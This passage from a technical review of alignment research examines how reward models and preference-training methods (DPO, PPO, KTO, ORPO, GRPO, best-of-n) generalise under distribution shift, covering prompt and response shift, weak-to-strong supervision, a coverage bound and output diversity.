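| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | – | – | – |

If ties count as half a win, the models trained on shifted data had win rates of about 45 per cent for time, 6 per cent for user group and 5 per cent for region.

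By both measures, prompts shifted less between user groups than over time, yet the losses were about twice as high, partly because the oracles are not equivalent. For a test on month 5, the oracle trained on months 0 to 5 and its opponent on, say, months 0 to 2. Their training data overlapped heavily, and only about a sixth of the oracle's data came from the test month. In the other two comparisons, all of the oracle's data came from the test group or region, and none of its opponent's did. The 44 per cent figure therefore probably understates the harm from shifts over time.

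The size of the other losses is still surprising. Better training data in one group can't explain them, because the researchers tested every pair of groups in both directions. A model with better data should have won some comparisons on other groups' prompts, but such wins averaged only 2 per cent. The random baseline in the table covers only the shift measures, so it is hard to tell how much of an 87 per cent loss rate is due to the shift and how much to some feature of the set-up. A useful control would compare two models trained on separate samples from the same group, which should win about equally often.

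Within each type of shift, losses tended to increase with distance. Losses over time grew with the delay between training and test. Tokyo and California prompts were unusually similar for two regions, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77 per cent of comparisons on California prompts, below the regional average of 88 per cent.

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly, as if the model were part of a work routine. One of the Paris prompts was in French, although the researchers had tried to keep only English prompts. The regional shift therefore includes some change of language.

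Perplexity was a poor indicator of whether a prompt was out-of-domain. Prompts from different user groups had slightly lower perplexity than random samples. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already exposed the models to all kinds of text. A prompt can therefore have low perplexity even when the model hasn't learned how that group of users wants it answered.

### Changing prompts and responses separately

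Most research on reward models under distribution shift measures accuracy on labelled pairs of responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half credit when the two responses get equal scores, so a model with no information gets 50 per cent.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, made an early attempt to separate prompt shift from response shift. They tested a reward model trained on English summaries by machine-translating the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows the model's accuracy.

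| | English summaries | Translated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| English posts | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Translated posts | 70.3% | 64.4% |

Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Some of the second drop may come from the translation itself, which can blur the differences that led people to prefer one summary. But LeVine and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. Even with completely random posts, accuracy fell less than they expected. The reward model's scores seem to have depended largely on the summaries themselves, and less on how well they matched the post.

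Response shift also made the reward model overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 14.5 to 20.0 points with translated summaries, but fell to 10.8 with translated posts. Random word changes to the summaries caused the most overconfidence at moderate levels, where accuracy fell faster than confidence. At heavy levels, confidence fell too. A slightly unusual response may therefore be riskier to score than an obviously strange one.

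LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect shifted inputs from the reward scores alone, using a quantity called the energy score:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

The energy score is high when both responses get low reward scores. Given a random shifted pair and a random ordinary pair, it ranks the shifted pair as more unusual 73 per cent of the time for translated summaries and 63 per cent for translated posts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The weak result for posts isn't surprising, because the energy score depends on the level of the reward scores, and preference training does not determine that level for each prompt.

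### Explicit and implicit reward models

A policy trained with DPO also contains an implicit reward model. Researchers can rank responses by the term β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from the DPO loss, as they would with an explicit reward model's score.

Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same data, using three base models and three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of base model and training data.

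| Reward model | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |

Neither explicit nor implicit reward models had an advantage in-domain. Out-of-domain, the explicit model did better in more than 90 per cent of the experiments, with an average lead of about 3 points. In-domain results can be misleading. With Gemma-7B trained on Anthropic's data, the implicit model led by 3.6 points in-domain (75.3 per cent against 71.7) but trailed by 2.0 out-of-domain (66.3 against 68.3). Both kinds lost at least 10 points on average when the dataset changed, so the change mattered far more than the choice between them, although some of that loss may reflect harder tests.

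The datasets in this comparison differ in prompts, responses and labels, so Lin and colleagues ran two better-controlled tests with Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same people labelling both sets. For response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and had two versions of Llama 3 write new responses to its held-out prompts. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs, as it had for the original dataset. The explicit model did better in both tests.

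One plausible reason is that the implicit reward sums changes in the probability of each token, so it depends on a response's exact wording. If DPO has made certain phrases more probable, a good response that uses other phrases may receive little reward. An explicit model scores the response as a whole, so it is more likely to recognise the same quality in different words. Lin and colleagues also mention the conjecture that learning to write preferred responses is harder than learning to recognise them.

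With Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena votes, however, the implicit model was about 1 point better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. When the same base model was trained on Anthropic's data, the implicit model was 5 points worse on both Nectar and Chatbot Arena. The implicit model seems to keep up when it moves from one chat dataset to a similar one, but to fall behind when the change is larger.

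The difference can also affect training. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. After two rounds on new prompts, the length-controlled win rate on *AlpacaEval* was 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward model and 11.1 per cent with the implicit one.

### When in-domain gains don't transfer

Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation, a setting meant to resemble a future in which people supervise models more capable than they are. A small "teacher" model trains on half of a preference dataset and then labels the other half, and a larger "student" model trains on those labels. The student succeeds if it becomes more accurate than its teacher.

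The experiments used three helpfulness datasets (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's) and three harmlessness datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and Anthropic's). The teacher models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the student models had 8 billion. Each student was trained on one dataset and tested on all three in its category.

Three metrics compare the student with its teacher. Weak-to-strong raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the training dataset. Absolute out-of-domain gain is the same difference on another dataset. Net transfer score is the out-of-domain gain minus any amount by which the student fell below the teacher in-domain. A student that is 2 points worse than its teacher in-domain and 8 points better out of domain has a net transfer score of 6.

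The table shows four results that an in-domain test would not have predicted. "Plain" students learned directly from the teacher's labels. "Confidence" students did too, but also had an incentive to make confident predictions. ANCHOR is the researchers' own method.

| Student and training data | Method | In-domain gain | Gain on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Plain | +1.74 | +0.60 (Anthropic Helpful) |
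| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | Confidence | +3.26 | −0.31 (RAIL) |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | ANCHOR | +0.33 | −2.61 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | Confidence | −2.12 | +8.06 (Anthropic Helpful) |

The loss of 0.31 points on RAIL could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the 3-point gain the same student made in-domain. In the last row, by contrast, a student that looked worse than its teacher in-domain transferred much better. That teacher got only 53 per cent on Anthropic's data, so it was easy to beat.

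Some summary figures hide these failures. Researchers often measure the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on the original labels, then report how much of it the student has closed. For a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap was only about 0.08 points, so a gain of 1.2 points gave a figure of 1,537 per cent. The same student was 0.39 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

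The teacher's mistakes explain only a small part of the poor transfer. On average, plain students scored 6.4 points lower out-of-domain than a strong model trained on the test dataset's own labels. Strong models trained on the original labels of a different dataset scored 5.2 points lower, so the teacher's labels account for the remaining 1.2 points.

ANCHOR penalises the student for moving its internal representation of responses away from the pretrained model's. The penalty is meant to preserve general features from pretraining that are useful for judging responses and that fine-tuning on one dataset can overwrite. The method reduced the part due to the teacher's labels from 1.2 points to 0.2, but the 5.2 points due to the choice of dataset remained.

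Le and colleagues warn that their tests change several things at once. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, while Anthropic's helpfulness data average 162 and 56. The labeling also differs, since several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's responses on several qualities. The experiments therefore can't show whether a student failed because of new prompts, new responses or a new standard. More varied prompts won't fix a failure caused by judges disagreeing about what counts as a good answer.

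### A theory of coverage

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive an upper limit on how wrong an average reward score can be after a shift. They assume that every response has a true reward between 0 and 1, and that the reward model estimates it with some error. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data, then

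$$\big|\text{average reward score} - \text{average true reward}\big| \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon$$

The coverage coefficient C measures how well the training data cover the prompts and responses in the test. Each prompt–response pair has a ratio, its probability in the test divided by its probability in the training data, and C is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training data. If the two distributions are the same, every ratio is 1 and so is C. Pairs that are common in the test but rare in training make C large.

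Tang and colleagues then split the coefficient into a prompt part and a policy part:

$$C \le C_{\text{prompt}}\cdot C_{\text{policy}}, \qquad C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_{x} \rho(x)^2 \,/\, \rho_{\text{label}}(x)}$$

Here ρ is the distribution of test prompts and ρ_label is the distribution of prompts in the preference data. The sum over all prompts equals the average of the squared ratios over the labelled prompts. The policy part does the same for responses, comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the model that generated the labelled responses, and takes the value for the worst prompt.

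Suppose that 90 per cent of the labelled prompts are Reddit posts and 10 per cent are news articles, and that all prompts of one kind are alike. If the test set contains only news articles, they are ten times as common as in training, so the prompt part is √(1²/0.1), or about 3.2. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the prompt part is about 1.7.

For the policy part, suppose best-of-16 sampling draws from the same model that produced the labelled responses. The coefficient is then 16/√31, or about 2.9. With ε = 0.05, the average reward score could be wrong by up to 0.14 on the original mix of prompts and by up to 0.45 on news alone. The two parts multiply, so the same prompt shift allows a larger error when the policy has also moved a long way.

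The limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful for reinforcement learning. The policy part is at least e^(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 10 on a single prompt makes it at least 148. The limit then allows an error larger than the whole reward scale. The theory is more useful for showing where errors can come from than for calculating their size.

The full result concerns the reward after the KL penalty and has two more terms. One is the sampling error from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. The other is the error from clipping, a common practice in which developers cap extreme values of the KL penalty to keep training stable. A larger test reduces the sampling error but not the errors from clipping or poor coverage.

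The limit depends on assumptions that out-of-domain tests often break. Every prompt and response that can occur in the test must also have been possible in the training data. If the labelled prompts include no news, the ratio is infinite and the theory gives no limit. The theory also assumes a single true reward, so it doesn't cover preference shift. ε measures the error in the score, but preference labels provide information only about differences between scores. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't observe ε.

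When researchers score several policies on the same prompts with the same reward model, the prompt part and ε are the same for every policy. Only the policy part differs, so the policy that has moved furthest has the most room for error in its score. That score may still be accurate, because an upper limit can be far above the actual error.

### A reward model designed to transfer

The maths results above come from a test of CausalRM, which Yang and colleagues designed to ignore features such as length and flattery. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the language model's whole internal representation of a response. CausalRM splits that representation into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second scorer is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. This pushes information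 about quality into the first part, and a separate penalty limits how much else that part can hold.

In one test, the researchers planted a misleading cue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred responses in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to both kinds equally often. Compared with training on clean data, the standard reward model's in-domain accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only 1.7.

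CausalRM's advantage was smaller on ordinary dialogue data. Yang and colleagues trained the reward models on Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data and also tested them on four other datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA. CausalRM's accuracy was 72.3 per cent in-domain and 62.3 per cent out-of-domain, compared with 70.6 and 59.7 for the standard model. Its lead was 1.7 points in-domain and 2.6 points out-of-domain, but its accuracy still fell by 10 points out-of-domain.

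The researchers then used PPO to train a policy on each reward model and had Qwen3-Max compare the responses. The table shows how often the CausalRM policy won, tied and lost. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier attempts to make reward models more robust by changing their internal representations.

| Opponent | In-domain: win / tie / lose | Out-of-domain: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 72.2 / 21.6 / 6.2 | 60.5 / 28.9 / 10.6 |
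| PPO with standard reward model | 54.8 / 33.1 / 12.1 | 51.3 / 32.6 / 16.1 |
| PPO with InfoRM | 45.5 / 37.6 / 16.9 | 38.7 / 41.8 / 19.5 |
| PPO with GoalRM | 42.3 / 41.6 / 16.1 | 31.6 / 50.6 / 17.8 |

The CausalRM policy won more often than it lost in every comparison. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate against the standard policy was 71 per cent in-domain and 68 per cent out-of-domain. Against the GoalRM policy, it was 63 per cent in-domain and 57 per cent out-of-domain.

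All four leads shrank out-of-domain, although CausalRM's accuracy leads over the standard reward model and GoalRM were larger there. Against GoalRM, most of the lost wins became ties. The leads may have shrunk because PPO used only in-domain prompts, so the choice of reward model changed the policies' behaviour most on such prompts. The policies and the judge all belong to the Qwen family, but any bias in the judge towards that family should largely cancel out because every policy started from the same model.

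## How alignment methods compare in and out of domain

In the CausalRM experiments, every policy was trained with PPO and only the reward model changed. To compare alignment methods, researchers instead keep the training data fixed and change the method. They usually test out-of-domain performance by switching from Reddit posts to news articles.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

An early out-of-domain test, from 2023, compared only DPO and PPO. Rafailov and colleagues took the policies they had trained with each method to summarise Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one in the dataset, using the same instructions as for Reddit but with "forum post" changed to "news article".

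At a sampling temperature of 0, where the policies always pick the most probable next token, DPO won 36 per cent of these comparisons and PPO won 26 per cent. At a temperature of 0.25, which adds slight randomness, DPO won 31 per cent and PPO won 23 per cent. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the results at temperature 0 imply that DPO would win about 62 per cent of direct comparisons with PPO.

There was some reason to expect PPO to generalise better than DPO, because it trains on more prompts. PPO also uses Reddit posts that have no preference labels, while DPO learns only from the labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues call the result initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO. The test covered only two methods and one new domain, so it can't show much more than that.

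Kirk and colleagues soon ran a fuller comparison. They trained LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the Reddit data from Stiennon and colleagues, using SFT and then PPO, and also tested best-of-16. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of news articles and held-out Reddit posts with human-written references.

Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on Reddit, followed by PPO and then SFT, and the order was the same on news. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so PPO's generalisation gap was no smaller than SFT's.

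The best-of-16 result also shows that the reward model still chose news summaries better than chance. Best-of-16 and SFT lost about the same number of points on news, so best-of-16 kept its lead, which it would not have had if the reward model had picked summaries at random. On labelled pairs of summaries, the reward model's accuracy was 75.8 per cent for Reddit and 71.6 per cent for news. Kirk and colleagues argue that even this small drop may not be a real loss, because people agree with each other less about news summaries, which lowers the highest accuracy any reward model could reach. Training a second reward model on news comparisons would show how much accuracy was possible.

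They repeated the summarisation test with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models. They trained on parts of the Reddit dataset, tested on other parts, and used scores from a LLaMA-based reward model instead of GPT-4's judgments. At the largest size, best-of-n again came first and SFT last, and this order held out-of-domain for three ways of splitting the data. Reward scores and win rates therefore gave the same ranking, although the two tests used different policies and distribution shifts.

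### Instruction following and harder shifts

Kirk and colleagues also tested instruction following, using public SFT, PPO and reward models from the AlpacaFarm project. The in-domain test used newly generated instructions of the same kind as the training data. The easier out-of-domain test was *AlpacaEval*. For the harder one, the researchers generated "Sequential Instructions", which ask for several steps, often with each building on the last. The reference responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

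PPO had the highest win rate on all three test sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. On the summarisation test, best-of-16 ranked first and PPO second. Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate why the order differed, but they note that the tasks are very different and the training procedures weren't identical.

The three methods had similar generalisation gaps on AlpacaEval, but PPO's gap was much smaller than SFT's on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that PPO's advantage grows with the size of the distribution shift, which could explain why models trained with PPO do well with real users, whose requests vary widely. The evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from only two test sets, which also differ in the kind of task.

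When GPT-4 compared the policies directly with SFT, the win rates of PPO and best-of-16 were both about 3.5 points higher on *AlpacaEval* than in-domain. The gaps on *AlpacaEval* had not shown this difference.

Such a change can occur even when the gaps are equal, because the same change in score moves a win rate less near 0 or 100 per cent than near 50. Suppose PPO's win rate against the references falls from 55 to 45 per cent and SFT's falls from 35 to 25. Both gaps are 10 points, but under the Bradley–Terry model PPO's score falls by 0.40 and SFT's by 0.48, so PPO's head-to-head win rate over SFT rises from 69 to 71 per cent.

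A later study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), used the same two out-of-domain sets and did not find PPO's advantage. It also started from LLaMA-7B and AlpacaFarm's SFT recipe, then trained policies with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of instruction and safety data. Llama-3.1-70B judged separate qualities of the responses, such as factual accuracy and conciseness, rather than which response was better overall. A policy won if its response was at least as good as the reference, so ties counted as full wins.

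PPO's success rate on factual accuracy was 19 points lower on *AlpacaEval* than on the in-domain set, and SFT's was 14 points lower. On Sequential Instructions, PPO's rate was 2 points lower than in-domain, while SFT's was 2 points higher, KTO's 6 points higher and DPO's 9 points higher. Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO maintain factual accuracy best out of domain.

The two studies can both be right, because a response can be better overall without being more accurate. Some of the PPO advantage in the earlier study may also come from length, because GPT-4 often chooses longer answers. Janiak and colleagues observe that the AlpacaFarm PPO model, which Kirk and colleagues used, strongly tends to write long answers, while their own PPO model does not. But longer answers may be more complete when an instruction has several steps, in which case choosing them was correct.

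The differences were much larger on harmful requests. The table shows how often each policy gave unsafe help at a temperature of 1. The in-domain requests come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the out-of-domain ones come from two other safety datasets.

| Method | In-domain | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
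| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

In-domain, KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. But on DataAdvisor, which is out of domain, KTO helped with about a third of the harmful requests, while PPO helped with one in fifty. A developer who saw only the in-domain results would have had no sign of this difference. The SFT results aren't a fair test of SFT as a method, because that model was trained without safety data.

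Best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model, but best-of-16 was far less safe. PPO needs the reward model only during training, on in-domain prompts, and the trained policy then applies what it learned to new prompts. For every new prompt, best-of-16 needs a safe response among its samples and a reward model that picks it. If the SFT model had the same 9 per cent chance of a safe response on every DataAdvisor prompt, about 77 per cent of prompts would have at least one safe response among 16 samples. Best-of-16 gave a safe response to only 26 per cent, so either the safe responses were concentrated on a few prompts or the reward model often scored unsafe responses higher.

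### Six methods on two base models

Karouzos and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They trained two open base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with SFT and five preference methods (DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO). They tested each policy on one of three shifts: from Reddit posts to news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, or from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

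For the first two shifts, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each response with a reference. For summarisation, the reference was the dataset's own summary, and for questions it was the response people had preferred. For the third shift, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged unsafe responses.

The table shows win rates on summarisation when all the training data came from Reddit. Each preference method started from the SFT model in the first row.

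| Method | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 67.3% | 54.0% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 42.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Llama results that DPO, KTO and ORPO specialise too much in the source domain. DPO's gap between domains is 31.8 points, and GRPO's is 3.8. They suggest that DPO trains repeatedly on a fixed set of Reddit preference pairs, so each step reinforces whatever distinguishes those pairs. PPO and GRPO train on new responses from the current policy, so they have no fixed set of pairs to overfit.

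The gap between Reddit and news win rates makes DPO look worse than it is. On news, the Llama policy trained with DPO won 58.1 per cent of comparisons and the one trained with GRPO won 58.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 500 articles. On Reddit, DPO was 27 points ahead of GRPO. Part of DPO's gap also comes from the untrained Llama model, which scored 29 points lower on news than on Reddit.

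PPO has the opposite problem. Its gap of −15.4 points overstates how well it generalises, because the gap comes partly from a poor result on Reddit. The SFT model that PPO started from won 59.6 per cent there, and PPO training lowered this to 44.3, even though it used Reddit data throughout. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's well-known instability, which may have made the policy lose some of what it learned in SFT. On news, this judge's verdicts show a rise from 36.1 to 59.7 per cent, which is hard to explain.

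With OLMo, the ranking changes almost completely. ORPO is first in both domains, although with Llama it was last on news. OLMo's win rates after DPO, KTO and SFT are close to the untrained model's 42 per cent on Reddit and 39 per cent on news. The test prompts, references and judge were the same for both base models, so these can't explain the difference.

Small changes to the training recipe mattered as much as the choice of method. Skipping the SFT stage and applying DPO directly to Llama gave win rates of 85.2 per cent on Reddit and 38.3 per cent on news, which are 5 and 20 points lower than with SFT first. Both recipes are "DPO trained on Reddit data", so a paper's out-of-domain result is hard to interpret unless the recipe is specified. ORPO, which was designed to work without a separate SFT stage, did better on news without one, winning 47.6 per cent, 12 points more than in the table.

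The methods still differed little from one another when the questions changed from engineering to cooking. With Llama, the six methods won between 54 and 61 per cent on engineering and between 58 and 62 per cent on cooking. The untrained model won 61 per cent on cooking, so the judge could detect little effect from most of the training. The judge also tended to accept engineering-style answers to cooking questions, which hides part of the effect of changing domain.

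On harmful requests, KTO did best among the methods that used only source-domain data, at least with OLMo. Without an SFT stage, 74.5 per cent of its responses to cybercrime requests and 76.5 per cent of its responses to requests about violence were safe, compared with 55.2 and 58.1 per cent for DPO trained the same way. The best recipe for KTO depended on the task. Adding an SFT stage raised its win rate on news summaries from 41.0 to 51.1 per cent, but with Llama it lowered the safety score on violence from 70.5 to 35.5 per cent.

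### Adding data from the target domain

Karouzos and colleagues also tried two ways of training on news articles. The simpler one adds the articles and their published summaries to the SFT stage and leaves the preference data unchanged. With Llama, this raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1 to 68.5 per cent and lowered its win rate on Reddit by only 2 points.

The other way, pseudo-labelling, creates preference data for the target domain without human labels. A larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes three summaries of each news article. Each becomes the chosen response in a pair, with the published summary as the rejected one. The policy then trains only on this data.

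Pseudo-labelling produced the highest win rates in the study. On news, Llama policies reached 83.4 per cent with SFT, 83.0 with KTO, 82.4 with ORPO, 80.2 with GRPO and 78.5 with DPO. PPO gained little, reaching 61.4 per cent. SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO did nearly as well with a tenth of the synthetic data.

SFT ranked first although it was not trained on rejected responses. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger teacher model, which any of the methods allows, and training on comparisons added nothing measurable. The test also suits this training unusually well, because the policies learned to write like the teacher and were judged against published summaries of the kind that DPO, KTO and ORPO had learned to reject. In a check of 200 pairs, the judge preferred the teacher's summary to the published one 96.5 per cent of the time.

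The gain could come from the teacher's skill or from training on news. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues had the teacher summarise Reddit posts as well. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training data | SFT, Reddit | SFT, news | DPO, Reddit | DPO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.6% | 36.1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.4% | 44.2% | 90.5% | 62.9% |
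| Teacher's summaries of news articles | 95.7% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Training on better summaries of Reddit posts raised SFT's win rate on news by 8 points, and switching from Reddit posts to news articles raised it by another 39. For DPO, the gains were 5 and 16 points. Training on news therefore accounts for more than three quarters of each method's gain. The news dataset was also larger, but size probably explains little of the gain, given the results with a tenth of the data. News articles are on average more than twice as long as Reddit posts, so some of the benefit may come from training on longer texts.

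An earlier experiment at Nvidia reached a similar conclusion about prompts for general chat. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, built two preference datasets with the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model. One used prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and the other used prompts written by language models. A large reward model scored several responses to each prompt. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random response as the rejected one.

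The researchers then tested both trained policies on 1,024 held-out real prompts, which were in-domain for one policy and out-of-domain for the other. They used the same large reward model to measure each policy's average reward and its win rate over the SFT model, treating the reward model's preferences as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model.

Average reward and win rate rose steadily during training, and the policy trained on real prompts did better. Scores on MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test judged here by Mistral Large 2, fluctuated so much over three training runs that they hardly showed a difference. A researcher relying on MT-Bench might have concluded that the source of the prompts didn't matter.

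The steadier measures benefit from using more prompts and from measuring exactly what the training optimised. Both come from the same reward model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Sun and colleagues chose this design to test how well a method optimises a given set of preferences, and they leave open whether people would have noticed the improvement.

### The cost in variety

The policies with the highest win rates on news were also among the most repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama policy write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1. They turned the summaries into embeddings and calculated semantic diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between summaries of the same article. A score of 0 would mean that all 16 summaries had practically the same meaning.

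| Method | Trained on Reddit data | Trained on the teacher's news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO had almost no variety left after pseudo-labelling. PPO and GRPO kept more, perhaps because they learn from their own responses instead of copying the teacher's. This advantage depends on the training data, since PPO had the least variety of all six methods with the original Reddit data.

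Low variety among the 16 summaries of an article isn't necessarily a fault. An article has a limited number of main points, and summaries that agree on them may be more trustworthy than summaries that differ. Karouzos and colleagues found fewer contradictions between the summaries after pseudo-labelling, which supports this view.

Repetition across unrelated articles is harder to defend. The pseudo-labelled DPO policy began its summaries of an article on food trends and one on a Greek island with "The article discusses", and continued both in the same pattern. About 10 per cent of its summaries followed this template, compared with 0.2 per cent of the published summaries and of those from the policy trained on Reddit. The teacher used the template in 10.5 per cent of its summaries, so the policy evidently learned the template from it.

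GPT-5-nano didn't penalise the template because it saw one article at a time, and each summary was fluent and sensible on its own. An editor reading fifty summaries in a row would soon notice the repetition, but a judge can't detect it from a single pair, and win rates don't measure variety.

Kirk and colleagues had found a milder form of both problems. Their PPO policy's summaries of any one post were much more alike than SFT's, in wording and in meaning, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 didn't make summaries of different posts more alike on either measure, so the reward model alone can't be the cause. Strengthening the KL penalty to restore variety instead lowered both variety and the win rate.

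### Where the studies agree and conflict

SFT on Reddit summaries transferred poorly to news across the studies. It came last on news in Kirk and colleagues' test and with OLMo, and with Llama it scored within a point of the last-placed method. The training data may explain this as much as the method does, since SFT used only Reddit users' own summaries. SFT came first when it was trained on the teacher's summaries of news.

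All the studies that measured output variety found that preference training tends to reduce it. Janiak and colleagues found that every method except ORPO produced less variety in meaning than SFT.

The results for PPO conflict most. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation test, PPO beat SFT on both Reddit and news, and its score fell about as much as SFT's from Reddit to news. In Karouzos and colleagues' test with Llama, PPO was 15 points worse than SFT on Reddit and 24 points better on news. DPO led PPO by 10 points on news in 2023, but in 2026 the two scored about the same on news with both Llama and OLMo. On harmful requests, PPO was among the safest methods in Janiak and colleagues' study, but in Karouzos and colleagues' study, OLMo's safety scores after PPO were within about 2 points of the untrained model's.

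The change of judge from GPT-4 to GPT-5-nano may explain some of the differences in summarisation. Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge against people only on the engineering and cooking questions, so its reliability on news summaries is less certain. On those questions, it agreed with individual annotators on 62 to 80 per cent of pairs, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But the choice of judge can't explain why the methods ranked so differently on Llama and OLMo, since the same judge scored both.

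Training settings are a more likely cause. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was ten times PPO's, so some of DPO's specialisation on Reddit may reflect heavier training. Learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because KTO's was slightly lower than PPO's and KTO still won 81 per cent of comparisons on Reddit. Janiak and colleagues trained PPO with a learning rate ten times higher than Karouzos and colleagues did, which may be why Janiak and colleagues' PPO policy learned to refuse harmful requests while Karouzos and colleagues' barely changed.

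Chance differences between training runs may also matter. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama with SFT on Reddit and then on news, it won only 35.2 per cent of comparisons on news. It won 54.9 per cent after SFT on news alone and 56.4 per cent after SFT on news and then Reddit. Training on news last should have helped on news, so either the order has a strong and unexpected effect or one of these runs went badly. They report only one win rate for each recipe, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Repeating the main recipes with several random seeds, and having both GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano score the same saved summaries, would show how much of the disagreement comes from training and how much from the judge.

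## Why in-domain and out-of-domain scores diverge

The Llama policy that Karouzos and colleagues trained with DPO on Reddit data won 89.9 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 58.1 per cent on news. The 31.8-point gap could reflect a fault in the policy, which may summarise news worse than Reddit posts. It could also come from the evaluation rather than the policy, because the published news summaries may be harder to beat than the Reddit authors' own, the judge may make more mistakes on news, or the test may have used too few prompts.

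The gap alone can't show which explanation is right. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of winning in each domain are the policy's score s minus the reference's score r, so

$$\text{gap in log-odds} = (s_{\text{in}} - r_{\text{in}}) - (s_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{out}})$$

Comparing the policy with the reference in each domain determines the difference in quality between them, but not the quality of either one. Reward scores have the same problem, because training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. A policy that leads the reference by 0.5 on Reddit wins 62 per cent of comparisons there. On news, its win rate falls to 38 per cent whether its own summaries are 1 unit worse or the references are 1 unit better. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need a further comparison, such as another policy tested on the same prompts.

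### Comparing with the untrained model

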